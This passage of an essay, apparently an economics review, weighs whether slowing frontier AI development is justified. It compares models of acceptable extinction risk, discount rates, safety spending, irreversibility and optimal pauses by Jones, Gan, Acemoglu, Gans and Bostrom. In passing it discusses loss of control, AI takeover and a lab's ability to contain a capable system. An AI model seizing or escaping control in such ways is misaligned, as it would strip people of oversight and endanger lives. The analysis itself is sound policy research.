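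Houlden reports a short calculation from Jones's work that shows why the figures are near 25 percent. Suppose a person discounts her own future at 1 percent a year and faces a 1 percent yearly chance of death. The rest of her life is worth 1/(0.01 + 0.01), or 50 years of present welfare. If AI halves her yearly chance of death, the rest of her life is worth 1/(0.01 + 0.005), or about 67 years. A 25 percent risk of immediate death reduces the 67 to 50, leaving her as well off as without AI. In his summary of the published article, Jones also gives a limit of about 25 percent and says it holds even with a social discount rate of zero.

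The prospect of longer lives is the best argument in the economic models for pressing ahead, and it appeals to what people want most from AI. But the argument depends on doubling life expectancy, which goes far beyond curing cancer, and the whole gain has to come from AI that society could not have without pressing ahead.

### Refusing AI or waiting for it

Jones's limits apply to a choice between accepting AI now and refusing it forever. People who want a slowdown would still receive the benefits later, so they would give up much less. His richer model can also be used to evaluate a delay in which society waits one year, with consumption growing at 2 percent and people dying at the usual rate, and then gets all the benefits of AI. The last column below shows how much the wait must lower the risk of extinction to be worthwhile, for an AI that raises growth to 10 percent a year.

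| Curvature γ | Yearly death rate with AI | Highest risk worth taking if the alternative is no AI ever | Fall in risk that makes a one-year wait worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | unchanged | 35% | 0.7 points |
| 1.01 | halved | 57% | 1.1 points |
| 2 | unchanged | 4.9% | 0.2 points |
| 2 | halved | 29% | 0.6 points |
| 3 | unchanged | 1.9% | 0.1 points |
| 3 | halved | 26.5% | 0.6 points |

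With γ at 2, a society that would accept a 29 percent risk of extinction to avoid losing AI's cures forever should still wait a year if waiting lowers the risk of extinction by 0.6 of a percentage point. The figures in the last column are upper limits. If a large risk would remain after the wait, a smaller reduction is enough to justify waiting, because people are less likely to live to enjoy the postponed benefits.

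In Gan's model, if the risk at full speed is only 10 percent, the first month of delay reduces it by 0.8 percentage points. So one well-used month could reduce risk by nearly as much as a year's delay must to be worthwhile, even in the table row least favourable to waiting. People who cite Jones's mortality results against a slowdown are judging a delay by the losses from a permanent ban.

Houlden adds pauses to the simpler model, in which society chooses how long to run the AI. He first corrects Jones's assumption that society has no growth when the AI is off, which favours AI. Houlden instead assumes 2 percent growth a year without AI and lets the risk build up over time. With 10 percent growth from AI, a 1 percent yearly risk and γ just above 1, the best running time falls from 37 years to 15. With γ at 2, society should no longer run the AI at all. The correction changes the results less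 if AI brings 30 percent growth, because 2 percent is small by comparison.

He then considers a six-month pause before an AI that brings 30 percent growth. The pause lowers the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. In the best case, it raises the expected value of the future by 3.27 percent, and in the worst case it lowers that value by roughly 0.4 percent. The pause is worthwhile only when γ is low and either society discounts the future little or the pause achieves the larger cut in risk. A high γ makes the pause less useful even though it makes people more cautious. Cautious people would run the AI for only a few years, so a slightly lower yearly risk would reduce their total danger only a little. People with a low γ, whose utility is nearly logarithmic, would run it for decades, so the pause would remove much more danger.

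Houlden also assumes that the pause has a small benefit, with six months of work removing at most a tenth of the risk. At the productivity that Gan derives from the AI Futures Project's judgements, six months of ordinary safety research would remove about 40 percent of the later hazard. Houlden's negative results therefore show only that an unproductive pause would leave cautious people worse off, not that they should oppose pausing in general.

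Finally, Houlden lets society choose the length of the pause, with the yearly risk falling by 10 or 20 percent a year while it waits. At the 10 percent rate, a five-year pause lowers the risk from 1 to 0.6 percent a year, and a 13-year pause lowers it to 0.27 percent. The original post concluded that a pause was worthwhile only if safety improved quickly and either γ or the discount rate was low. In August 2025 Houlden added a correction. His code had found the best choice only among nearby options and missed better ones further away. The corrected code found non-zero optimal pauses, so the original table is not good evidence that the best pause is no pause.

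### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, assumes that companies will build AI anyway and asks what society should pay to make it safer. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of GDP per head. If the danger falls within the next two decades, that could justify spending about 5 percent of GDP a year. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans effectively gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent.

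What people would pay to remove a risk is only half of the calculation, because the money also has to work. In the March 2025 version, Jones derives the best share of income to spend, s, from three quantities:

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones starts with deliberately low numbers: an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1 percent, and a remaining life worth 180 years of consumption. Multiplying them gives 1.8 percent of GDP.

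His full model starts with a 1 percent risk that humanity goes extinct after ten years. No amount of spending can remove more than half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove only half of the removable part. Even so, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. If the initial risk is 0.5 percent, the best share is still 8.3 percent.

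Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran the model 10 million times with different ones, including initial risks from zero to 2 percent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent, where the risk was tiny or money could do little about it. So "most scenarios" means about two thirds of the runs, over ranges that Jones chose himself. When he allowed initial risks of up to 10 percent, the share of runs in which the best level was at least 1 percent rose to 86.5 percent. His main range is cautious, since AI researchers' median estimates lie well above it.

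All these figures leave out future generations. The lives of people already here are enough to justify large sums, even if possible people have no claim on us. Jones considers $100 billion a year, a third of 1 percent of American GDP, easy to justify.

### What money can and cannot replace

Funding safety research can replace part of a slowdown. The money can pay for researchers and for computers that companies would otherwise use to serve customers. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan found that shifting resources this way could remove a good part of the danger without slowing capability research.

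But Jones's results show that time has value even when money is plentiful. If the danger arrives in five years, optimal spending in his model is 16.9 percent of GDP a year, which leaves a risk of 0.78 percent. If it arrives in 20 years, optimal spending falls to 10.2 percent a year and the remaining risk to 0.62 percent, though total spending over the period is higher.

Some safety knowledge also takes time to build, whatever the budget. At the productivity Gan assumes, a company that used all its computing power for safety would need at least 17 months to learn enough to keep its final model under his monthly limit on danger. That is almost as long as it takes to reach that model at full speed. Gan makes the pace of learning depend on the share of computing power used for safety, so a much larger budget might speed up learning more than he allows. Researchers would still need the results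 of one experiment to design the next, and they can't test a safety method on a model that nobody has built.

Spending on safety research also doesn't restrain the companies. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a separate paper on competition between them, Gan found that they race harder when they feel safer. Nor can spending reduce the part of the risk that research can't remove. If only a fifth of the risk is removable, Jones's best policy still costs 5.9 percent of GDP a year and lowers the risk only from 1 percent to 0.93 percent. When the danger comes from technology that people could decline to build, reducing the remaining risk requires building less or building later.

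A slowdown can't replace safety spending either. Houlden warns that pausing alone is unlikely to deliver safer AI, although his model assumes that it does. Jones's slides for a talk on his paper list "slow down and invest in safety research" as a possible way to reduce the risk. His estimate of what safety is worth can then serve as a budget for both lost growth and research grants.

He also suggests concentrating on narrow AI, for example in medical research. If that worked, people could get many of the cures even if the most general systems were delayed, and lower mortality would no longer be a reason to rush frontier AI. It is therefore more useful to know how many of the cures need frontier AI than how fast the economy could grow.

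### What the models leave out

Jones's calculations assume that dangerous AI would kill everyone. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) criticizes such work for assuming that misaligned superintelligence will harm humans. If AI systems with their own goals might find it worthwhile to leave people alone or trade with them, δ should be lower than the chance of losing control. But these models give extinction a utility of zero, and some outcomes could be worse. A lasting loss of control would count for more than extinction if it made life worse than death, and for less if it left people fairly comfortable.

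The value placed on life is also extrapolated far beyond its evidence. Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from small risks, such as those of dangerous jobs, and then apply it to a risk of 1 percent or even 30 percent. No labour market shows how much compensation people would demand to accept a 30 percent chance of death, let alone one shared by their children and everyone they know.

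The planner in Jones's model treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because each individual faces the same danger in both cases. Jones acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, and that adopting their view could lead to stricter limits.

The working paper on growth and extinction also leaves out investment in safety. Jones notes that it may be best to delay AI until nobody can lower the risk further, and only then apply calculations like his. If so, his limits on acceptable risk apply to launching a system that is already as safe as anyone can make it, and hardly anyone claims that frontier AI in 2026 is that safe.

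Finally, the models assume that the yearly risk is known. Nobody knows it, and people could learn something about it during a year of slower development, before they take a step they cannot reverse. Houlden mentions this benefit of a pause but does not model it. It could be large, because with logarithmic utility it is optimal to run the AI for 40 years if the yearly risk is 1 percent, but never to switch it on if the risk is 2 percent.

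## How does this accounting differ from an ordinary investment decision?

Companies and governments have a standard method for deciding whether to spend money now for benefits later. It works well for bridges and power stations, but it relies on assumptions that fail for frontier AI. If an analyst used it for AI anyway, counting faster growth as the return and catastrophe as one of the costs, most of these failures would make the case for speed look stronger than it is.

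### Judging a bridge

Suppose a bridge costs $100 million and saves its users $5 million a year for 40 years. The savings add up to $200 million, but economists count later dollars for less than present ones. They shrink each year's costs and benefits at a discount rate, r, and recommend the bridge if the sum is positive. The usual formula, which they call the Ramsey rule, is

r = ρ + γg

where g is the yearly growth of consumption per person. The first term is pure time preference, whose ethics philosophers dispute. The second allows for later people being richer. If consumption grows by 2 percent a year and γ is 1.25, an extra dollar does 2.5 percent less good each year, and a ρ of 0.5 percent brings r to 3 percent. At that rate the savings are worth about $116 million today, so the government should build the bridge. At 5 percent they are worth only $86 million, and it shouldn't.

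A discount rate meant for money gives absurd answers when applied to lives. At 5 percent a year, one person alive today outweighs 8 billion people living 500 years from now. Andrew Leigh, an economist and minister in the Australian government, made this point in *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture published by the Australian Treasury. Much of a typical discount rate comes from economic growth, and a person's life isn't worth less because people have grown richer.

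For this reason, the Green Book, Britain's official manual for judging public projects, has discounted health at 1.5 percent a year and most other benefits at 3.5 percent. Freeman and Groom (2026), who reviewed those rates for the government in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, would rather use one rate for everything and let the money value of health rise with incomes. If that value rises by about 2 percent a year, the two methods give nearly the same result.

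### Costs outside the contract

When a company borrows to build a bridge, its lenders agree to the risk and charge for it, but the people whom AI endangers have made no such agreement. If an AI project added 0.1 percentage points to everyone's risk of death, the expected toll among 340 million Americans would be 340,000 deaths, or $3.4 trillion at the usual $10 million a life. For investors who have put in $500 billion, an extra one-in-a-thousand chance of losing it all is an expected loss of $500 million. A thousand large shareholders would value the added risk to their own lives at only $10 million in total. The people who decide therefore bear about one part in 6,700 of the American loss, and an even smaller share of the worldwide loss.

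Governments usually deal with such costs by making companies pay for the harm they do. But nobody could collect compensation after an extinction, and even a lesser disaster could bankrupt a company before it had paid for much of the damage. To make companies account for these costs, governments have to tax or restrict them in advance.

People who are not yet born are even further outside the contract. Leigh observes that they can't vote, bargain, buy insurance or sue, and he calls extinction "the ultimate market failure" because most of those with a stake in preventing it don't exist yet. That part of his argument assumes that possible people matter, but his other reasons for expecting too little protection would hold even if only living people did. A country that pays for safety protects every other country for free, so each has a reason to let the others pay. Companies keep the profits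 from a stronger model, but much of the benefit of safety research goes to their rivals. Insurers can price house fires because they have records showing that about one house in 300 has a fire each year, but there is no such record for extinctions. A minister who prevents a disaster also has no visible result to show voters.

Leigh infers underinvestment from these incentives and does not measure it. Incentives don't determine everything. Leigh himself notes that astronomers have reduced the danger from asteroids by getting better at detecting them, and that the heads of the AI companies have asked for a slower pace. Some of AI's benefits also go to people outside the contract. A company that helps to cure a disease collects only a small part of what the cure is worth. Economists have therefore usually worried that innovation is too slow, as Joshua Gans notes in *How Learning About Harms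 Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). The size of the outside losses matters because they have to exceed the outside gains. A 0.1-percentage-point risk of death is a loss worth $10,000 for every American, so the gains would have to be large to offset it.

### A project that changes its own discount rate

One bridge has no visible effect on national growth, so an analyst can look up the growth rate g and treat it as fixed, but frontier AI might change g a great deal. If ρ is 1 percent and γ is 2, growth of 2 percent gives a discount rate r of 5 percent, and $1,000 received in 20 years is worth about $370 today. If AI raises growth to 10 percent, r rises to 21 percent and the same $1,000 is worth about $15. An analyst could therefore make AI's later benefits look huge by using the growth rate without AI, or trivial by using the rate with it, and neither would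 be correct. When a project is this large, the only sound method is to work out everybody's welfare in each possible future and compare the totals, as Jones does in his models.

The chance of survival causes a similar problem. Some discount rates include the yearly chance that everything ends, reasonably, because a benefit is worth less if nobody may be around to enjoy it. Suppose that chance is 1 percent and ρ is 0.5 percent. A steady stream of welfare is then worth 1/0.015, or about 67 times its yearly value. If a policy removed the danger, the stream would be worth 1/0.005, or 200 times its yearly value. An analyst who leaves the 1 percent in the discount rate when judging that policy will miss two thirds of the value of the future it protects. The mistake gets worse as the danger grows, because a project that endangers the future also raises the discount rate, which makes the future look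 less worth saving. The calculation has to treat the chance of survival as something the decision affects.

### How official rules treat catastrophe

The British discount rate long included a term of this kind. According to HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*, the 3.5 percent rate consisted of 0.5 percent for pure time preference, 2 percent for growth and 1 percent for catastrophic and systemic risk. HM Treasury adds that a higher value for the last term means society should consume more in the near term. That makes sense for a danger nobody can influence, such as a natural disaster unrelated to the project, but not for one the government could reduce.

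In September 2026 the Treasury announced that it would cut the rate to 3 percent, as Parashuraman reported for Reuters. Freeman and Groom had recommended that figure and derived it differently. They set ρ at 0.5 percent, γ at 1.25 and growth at 1.5 percent, then subtract 0.5 percent because the possibility of rare disasters makes it wise to save more. They round the result, 1.875 percent, up to 2 after comparing it with bond yields and other evidence. They keep the extra 1 percent, but justify it instead by the fact that most public projects pay off best when the economy is doing well and people need the money least.

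The recommended rate is 1.5 percent for projects that pay off when society is in serious trouble, such as preparations for a pandemic. This rate and the standard one both fall for later years. A benefit of £1 million in 100 years would be worth about £78,000 today if the project were classified under the standard rates, and £339,000 under the lower ones.

The lower discount rate would suit a slowdown of frontier AI if the slowdown prevented recoverable disasters. If an AI-run cyberattack wrecked the economy, people would be poor, so each pound of avoided damage would be very valuable to them. Extinction is different because it leaves no poor survivors to help. Preventing it is valuable because people go on living, and they may well be rich. Adjusting a discount rate for money cannot account for that value.

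For projects that transform the economy, or whose effects last more than 125 years, Freeman and Groom recommend an explicit analysis of welfare instead of their discount rates. They also recommend that analysts account for irreversible losses by valuing the options a decision keeps open. By their standards, nobody should judge frontier AI by discounting its profits at 3 percent.

American agencies assess regulations under Circular A-4, guidance from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. In 2025 President Trump restored the 2003 version, which tells agencies to discount a regulation's future effects at both 3 and 7 percent a year. A 2023 revision had lowered the main rate to 2 percent. A loss of $1 trillion in 50 years counts as $228 billion today at 3 percent and $34 billion at 7 percent. Neither rate includes a term for catastrophe. However, the circular lets agencies add a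 calculation at a lower rate when a rule affects later generations, and it recognises the value of delaying an irreversible decision until more is known. An agency that wanted to defend a slowdown could use both provisions.

### Nobody left to compensate

A project can pass a cost-benefit test even if it leaves some people worse off. A new road may ruin the view from some houses, but if drivers gain enough to pay the owners for the loss, economists call the road an improvement. They often do so even if the owners are never paid. The defence is that governments can make up for such losses through taxes and benefits, and that people who lose from one project will gain from others.

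Compensation for a risk of death has to be paid before people are exposed to it. In the example above, a company could offer every American $10,000 to accept the added 0.1-point risk. If AI's gains were large enough to cover the payments, and the company made them, living people might have little to complain about. They would have given up their claim to fairness by consent, as people do when they take a dangerous job for higher wages. No AI company has made such an offer.

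Later generations can't accept such an offer. The present generation could set up a trust fund for the people of 2100, or leave them more factories and better universities, but nobody will be there to receive these if humanity goes extinct. If the gamble succeeds, the beneficiaries will have suffered no harm that needs compensation. If humanity survives but permanently loses control of AI systems, there would be people to compensate, but those systems might control the money.

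In climate policy, economists can ask how much extra wealth would compensate future people for a hotter planet. The amount may be very large, but those people would exist and could use the money. The common reply that richer descendants will be able to look after themselves therefore has some force when the concern is ordinary environmental damage, but it fails for extinction because no one would be left to use the wealth.

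### Waiting in order to learn

A company that builds a factory too early can usually sell it at a loss, but some steps in AI may be impossible to reverse. That possibility makes waiting valuable even if safety research achieves nothing in the meantime, because society may get bad news before it takes a step it might not be able to undo, and it can still go ahead if the news is good.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models what this implies for the spread of AI through an economy. Each sector chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, each sector already using it has some chance of being unable to switch back, and the damage grows with the technology's power. Society learns by waiting, since each year without disaster makes it more likely that none is coming.

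The main example assumes a 20 percent chance that the technology is disastrous, in which case the disaster appears after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using the technology would then be unable to stop, and would suffer damage of one to five times their output. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that the technology is disastrous falls to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent. The best plan takes about 40 years to bring the technology into every sector if it raises annual growth from 2 to 2.6 percent, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8 percent.

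A better technology can warrant slower adoption because faster growth also makes a disaster worse, since the damage grows in step with the technology. And if most of the benefits lie far in the future, a delay of a few years gives up only a small share of them. When the damage is smaller than what the technology produces, the result reverses and faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner, although some gradualness is still worthwhile.

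The figures of 40 and 60 years are less reliable than the mechanism. In the model, the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so adopting it brings no benefit at first, whereas people already find today's AI useful. The 60-year figure also depends on setting growth at 3.8 percent and the discount rate at 4 percent. As growth approaches the discount rate, the model's best rate of adoption falls toward zero. The model also describes adoption across the economy, which a society could slow without slowing the development of stronger AI.

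Joshua Gans objects to Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that society discovers AI's dangers simply as time passes, as if researchers could find them all in a laboratory. He assumes instead that harms come to light only when people use AI, and that wider use reveals them sooner. His model has two periods. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period, the possible damage is 4, and the second period counts for 90 percent as much as the first. If nobody could learn anything, society should adopt AI only when the chance of damage is below 25 percent. If use reveals the truth and society can then stop, full adoption is worthwhile up to a chance of about 39 percent, because the knowledge gained justifies risking one bad period.

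If society can't reverse adoption, then with the same numbers, full adoption is right only when the chance of damage is below about 15 percent. At 20 percent, society should begin with roughly two thirds of full use and expand only if no harm appears. So irreversibility is a reason to limit initial use even in the model most favourable to speed.

Whether the lessons from moving fast justify the speed therefore depends on the kind of disaster. The Hugging Face incident revealed a danger while doing only as much harm as society could absorb, but nobody would be left to learn from extinction. Gans focuses on harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, and his argument is persuasive for those. It supports using existing models widely and watching them closely. It gives much less support to building a stronger model whose first serious failure might cause extinction.

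Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine both kinds of learning and allow them to depend on each other, as when a side effect appears only after people have used a technology for some time. Society then has to both use the technology and wait to learn about its effects. They recommend that regulators cap how much a technology may grow in each period and loosen or tighten the cap as news arrives, because slowing down now preserves the option to stop later.

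Acemoglu and Lensman find that companies adopt AI too early, and sometimes in the wrong order, because they bear only part of the damage. For example, a social media company might adopt AI early because it can profit from AI that floods the public with disinformation, even though it should be among the last to do so. A single tax on AI use cannot correct the order, so Acemoglu and Lensman suggest keeping AI out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

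### When gains and disasters come together

Investors protect themselves by holding many projects, so that gains on some cover losses on others. This works badly when the best and the worst results have the same cause. An AI that could cure most diseases and multiply incomes would have to be extremely capable, and a system that capable could also take control. A forecast that combines the growth from a very powerful AI with the risk from a weak one is therefore probably describing an impossible outcome.

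Suppose AI is equally likely to turn out weak or strong. A weak AI raises consumption by 10 percent and harms nobody. A strong one raises it tenfold but carries a 15 percent chance of extinction. Counting extinction as zero consumption, expected consumption rises to almost five times its present level, which would make AI an excellent investment. Jones's formula for yearly utility, with γ at 2, gives an average American 6 today. The weak AI raises this to 6.09. The strong AI gives survivors 6.9, but the chance of extinction lowers its expected utility to 5.87. The average of the two is 5.98, slightly worse than having no AI at all.

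Nearly all the extra consumption comes in the scenario where people are already so rich that they gain little from it, and all the danger is in that scenario too. If society could find out which kind of AI it was getting before committing, it would accept the weak one and refuse the strong one, which would be better than accepting or refusing both without knowing. A γ of 1 would change the conclusion, as it did in Jones's own calculations.

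Society also faces possible catastrophes other than AI, and the economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in 2015 that it can't evaluate them one at a time. Suppose that γ is 2 and there are four possible disasters, each of which would permanently cut consumption. People would give up 25 percent of their consumption to remove any one of them, and removing each costs 20 percent, so each project passes the ordinary cost-benefit test. But paying for all four would leave people with only 41 percent of their consumption, and under Martin and Pindyck's rule they would be worse off than if they had removed none. The best plan is to remove one or two, because each payment makes people poorer and the next one hurts more.

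Their result is a reason not to approve every measure that looks good in isolation, including an expensive slowdown. It applies less to a slowdown that costs little, since one that takes 1 percent of consumption hardly affects what people can afford to do about pandemics. Extinction risks also interact in the opposite way. If AI and engineered diseases each have a 50 percent chance of ending humanity, removing one danger raises the chance of survival from 25 to 50 percent, and removing the other then raises it from 50 to 100 percent. Reducing either risk therefore makes reducing the other more valuable.

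### What delay costs, and who could pay for it

Delaying AI has an opportunity cost, as delaying a bridge does. If AI's future benefits are worth $100 trillion today and the discount rate is 3 percent, receiving them all a year later costs about $3 trillion. An investor who risked only the project would accept that delay only if it cut the risk of losing the project by about 3 percentage points. Society also risks people's lives. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, so cutting the risk of extinction by less than 0.1 percentage points would justify the same delay.

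Delay can mean lost lives as well as lost money. Cancer kills roughly 600,000 Americans a year. If a slowdown postponed a complete cure by one year, the resulting deaths would equal the number expected from raising every American's risk of death by almost 0.18 percentage points. Most of those patients are old and would lose fewer years than the average person. Still, anyone who counts a small risk of extinction in lives must count these deaths in the same way.

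Gan reports the lost services and the lower risk from a slowdown separately and puts no price on either. At his fitted productivity of safety research, the cheapest version of learn-then-replay spends the first 7.5 months on safety, and customers lose 4.1 percent of the value of AI services over five years. The year-long version costs about three times as much because it has to work even if research is less productive, so good evidence about productivity would be very valuable. If those services were worth $10 trillion, the cheaper plan would cost $410 billion. A fall of about 0.012 percentage points in Americans' risk of death would be worth that much, although Gan's figure for services leaves out any deaths from delayed cures.

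People might accept that a slowdown is worthwhile and still ask why they should sacrifice for it when later generations gain the most. The philosopher John Broome answered this question for climate policy with a proposal he called "efficiency without sacrifice". Living people would cut their emissions and compensate themselves by consuming more and investing less in ordinary capital, such as factories and roads. Later people would inherit less capital but a better climate, and everybody would be better off. Broome thought it would be better still if living people made a sacrifice, but he expected them to act more readily if they didn't have to make one.

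The same arrangement could cover lost income from slowing AI. Suppose a slowdown costs Americans 1 percent of a $30 trillion economy a year for two years, or $600 billion in total. They invest about a fifth of their income, so they could consume as much as before by investing 5 percent less in those years. If capital earns 3 percent, their descendants 50 years later would be $2.6 trillion poorer, about 4 percent of one year's income by then. If it earns 7 percent, the loss would be more than a quarter of a year's income. Either loss seems worth accepting to avoid even a small chance of living under AI systems that no one can remove.

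It also avoids the flaw in the trust fund. Later people pay only if they exist, so extinction would leave no one owing or owed money. People alive today would gain some safety too, so their descendants would not have to cover the whole cost.

But investing less in roads can't save a patient who needs a drug that arrives two years too late. The extra consumption also wouldn't automatically reach the people who lost most from the delay; the government would have to tax some people and pay others. Broome's arrangement suits climate policy better because the cost of cutting emissions is mostly money. For AI, it works only to the extent that governments can keep medical progress going while slowing the most capable general models.

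## Is slowing justified if only people alive today count?

Patients who would die waiting for a cure have the strongest complaint against a slowdown, and no payment can compensate them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) develops their side of the argument by asking when people alive today should want someone to launch superintelligence, if only their interests count. The paper surprised readers of his earlier work, because in 2003 he had argued that very long delays can be worthwhile if they make humanity's survival more likely.

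### Surgery for a dying patient

People who oppose rapid AI development often compare it to Russian roulette, while Bostrom compares it to a heart operation. The patient may die in surgery, but without it she faces a small risk of death every day and will probably die within months. She might wait for a better surgeon, but she can't wait forever. The disease represents ordinary mortality, which kills about 170,000 people a day. Bostrom argues that everyone will die even if nobody builds advanced AI, in reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on the technology.

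His simplest model gives the average living person 40 more years without superintelligence. After a successful launch, he supposes, medicine would hold everyone's yearly chance of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy whenever

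(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60 instead of 40, the limit would be 33 percent. It would rise to 67 percent if life after the launch were also twice as good.

Like Jones's limits on acceptable risk, these figures apply to a choice between AI now and no AI ever. Most of the paper is about the more useful question of how long to wait.

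### How long the living should wait

For humanity as a whole, the best launch date balanced the yearly improvement in safety against the yearly chance of some other disaster. For an individual, the danger of waiting is her own death, which is much more likely. An average of 40 remaining years corresponds to a death rate of 2.5 percent a year. If safety research cuts the launch risk, p, by 10 percent a year, the two effects balance when

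0.1 × p / (1 − p) = 0.025

This gives a p of 20 percent, so living people do best if the launch happens as soon as the risk is below that. Bostrom's formula also counts the years people enjoy while they wait, and gives a limit of about 19 percent. With a 10 percent launch risk and a hazard to civilisation of 0.1 percent a year, humanity did best to wait 23 years. For living people with a personal death rate of 2.5 percent, the same launch risk is low enough that they do best with no wait.

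The 20 percent limit assumes a very long life after launch. If people could expect to live only 60 years after launch, Bostrom's formula would put the limit at about 6 percent. With a starting risk of 20 percent, the best wait would then be almost 11 years, compared with eight months if they could expect 1,400 years of life.

Bostrom calculates the best delay for many starting risks and rates of safety progress. If progress is quick, a short wait is best because the risk soon falls. Very slow progress also favours an early launch, since people would die waiting while safety barely improved. Long waits make sense only when the starting risk is high and safety research makes steady but moderate progress. He then adds assumptions one at a time, and the table below shows some of his results.

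| Model | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year | 80% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 8 months | 9.4 years | no wait | 14.3 years |
| Plus a 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years | 75.8 years |
| Plus life twice as good after launch | no wait | 6.7 years | no wait | 27.1 years |
| Plus diminishing value of extra years | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years | 31.7 years |

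Discounting favours delay because it greatly reduces the value of the centuries of life that a successful launch would add, but barely reduces the loss from an early death. In the most extreme case shown, the best delay is 76 years, and most people alive today would die before the launch.

A better life after launch favours speed, but once that life is attractive enough, improving it further changes little, because the decision then depends mostly on the chance of living to see it. With a 3 percent discount rate and safety improving by 10 percent a year, even an infinitely good life afterwards would not justify an immediate launch at a risk above 34 percent.

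The last row accounts for most people valuing ten more years less if they already expect to live for centuries. Few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. Bostrom represents this with a curvature of 0.26, a mild value that is typical of estimates in health economics. It lowers the acceptable risk in the simplest model only from 97 to 93 percent, while a curvature of 0.9 would lower it to 30 percent. Health economists get their estimates from people who expect ordinary lifespans, so nobody really knows how much a person would risk to live nine centuries instead of eight.

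Even with all these adjustments, the model's launch date carries a high risk. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the launch comes when the chance that everyone dies is still 21 percent.

### The living do not die at 2.5 percent a year

The 2.5 percent death rate overstates how many people would die during a short delay. About 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.75 percent of the people now alive. The higher rate spreads everyone's eventual death evenly over time, but most living people will die decades from now. At 0.75 percent, the launch limit in the basic model falls from 20 percent to about 7 percent. The limit would rise again as today's population aged and its death rate climbed, but a starting risk of 20 percent would still justify waiting several years instead of eight months.

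Safety research may also cut the risk by much more than 10 percent a year. Gan's reading of the AI Futures Project's judgements implies that a year of ordinary research would remove about 65 percent of the later hazard. The nearest rate in Bostrom's basic model is 50 percent a year. At that rate, the best wait is almost seven months if the risk starts at 5 percent, 2.6 years if it starts at 20 percent and 3.9 years if it starts at 50 percent. These waits are about as long as the slowdowns people proposed in 2026.

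The same comparison works for a single month. If a technology that ended nearly all death arrived a month later, about 5 million more people would die, or 0.06 percent of the living. In Gan's milder case, where the risk at full speed is 10 percent, the first month of delay lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.8 percentage points. Some of those catastrophes would be takeovers that leave people alive, but even if only a tenth of them killed everyone, the delay would save an expected 0.08 percent of the living, more than would die because of it. So a person who cares only about the living, and expects AI to abolish ageing, can still have good reason to want a slower pace. She has much less reason to want a pause of several decades, and none to want a permanent ban unless she thinks the launch is almost certain to fail.

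### Hurry first, then pause

Bostrom thinks the usefulness of delay depends on when it happens. In a more detailed model, he separates the time it takes to build a system capable of superintelligence from the time its makers hold it back afterwards. He expects safety research to speed up sharply once researchers have the actual system to study. In his main scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first few months after the system is built, then at 25 percent for a year, and much more slowly later. The best pause usually lasts between four and 15 months.

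If people could also shorten the building stage, they often should. If the system is ten years away and the starting risk is 50 percent, the best plan is to build it at once and wait 1.3 years before launching it, 8.7 years ahead of schedule. Bostrom's motto for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This reasoning supports developing frontier capabilities faster and holding back only at the end.

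Gan's model reverses the timing, so the most valuable months of delay come at the beginning and almost none come near the end. The disagreement is partly about how dangerous a finished system is before launch. In his main scenarios, Bostrom counts only ordinary deaths during the pause, as if researchers could keep the system safely in a laboratory while they improved it. He also considers a world where AI just short of superintelligence helps people make new bioweapons or provokes a major war. If that doubled the death rate during the pause, the best pause would be somewhat shorter. In Gan's model, companies are already using each new system, so a late pause leaves a very dangerous one running. The Hugging Face incident makes it hard to be confident that a laboratory could contain something far more capable.

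Bostrom also considers a pause in which researchers test the system and launch early if it keeps passing. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 percent. In another, it shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years. He warns that a badly run pause could drive the work into military programmes or to less careful countries, or become a permanent ban.

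### Which of the living gain from delay?

Averaging across everyone obscures a sharp conflict between age groups. Suppose again that safety improves by 10 percent a year and that success brings a very long life. An 85-year-old with a 10 percent chance of dying this year should want an immediate launch at any risk below 50 percent, and a patient with months to live might reasonably accept almost any risk. A healthy 20-year-old should want to wait if the risk is above 0.7 percent. Her death rate will rise as she ages, so she would not wait for perfect safety, but she could easily wait two decades.

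Poor people should also accept more risk than rich people, as in Jones's model, provided they share in the benefits. Bostrom finds that people in poor countries have fewer years left in which to wait, on average, than people in rich countries, although their younger populations narrow the gap.

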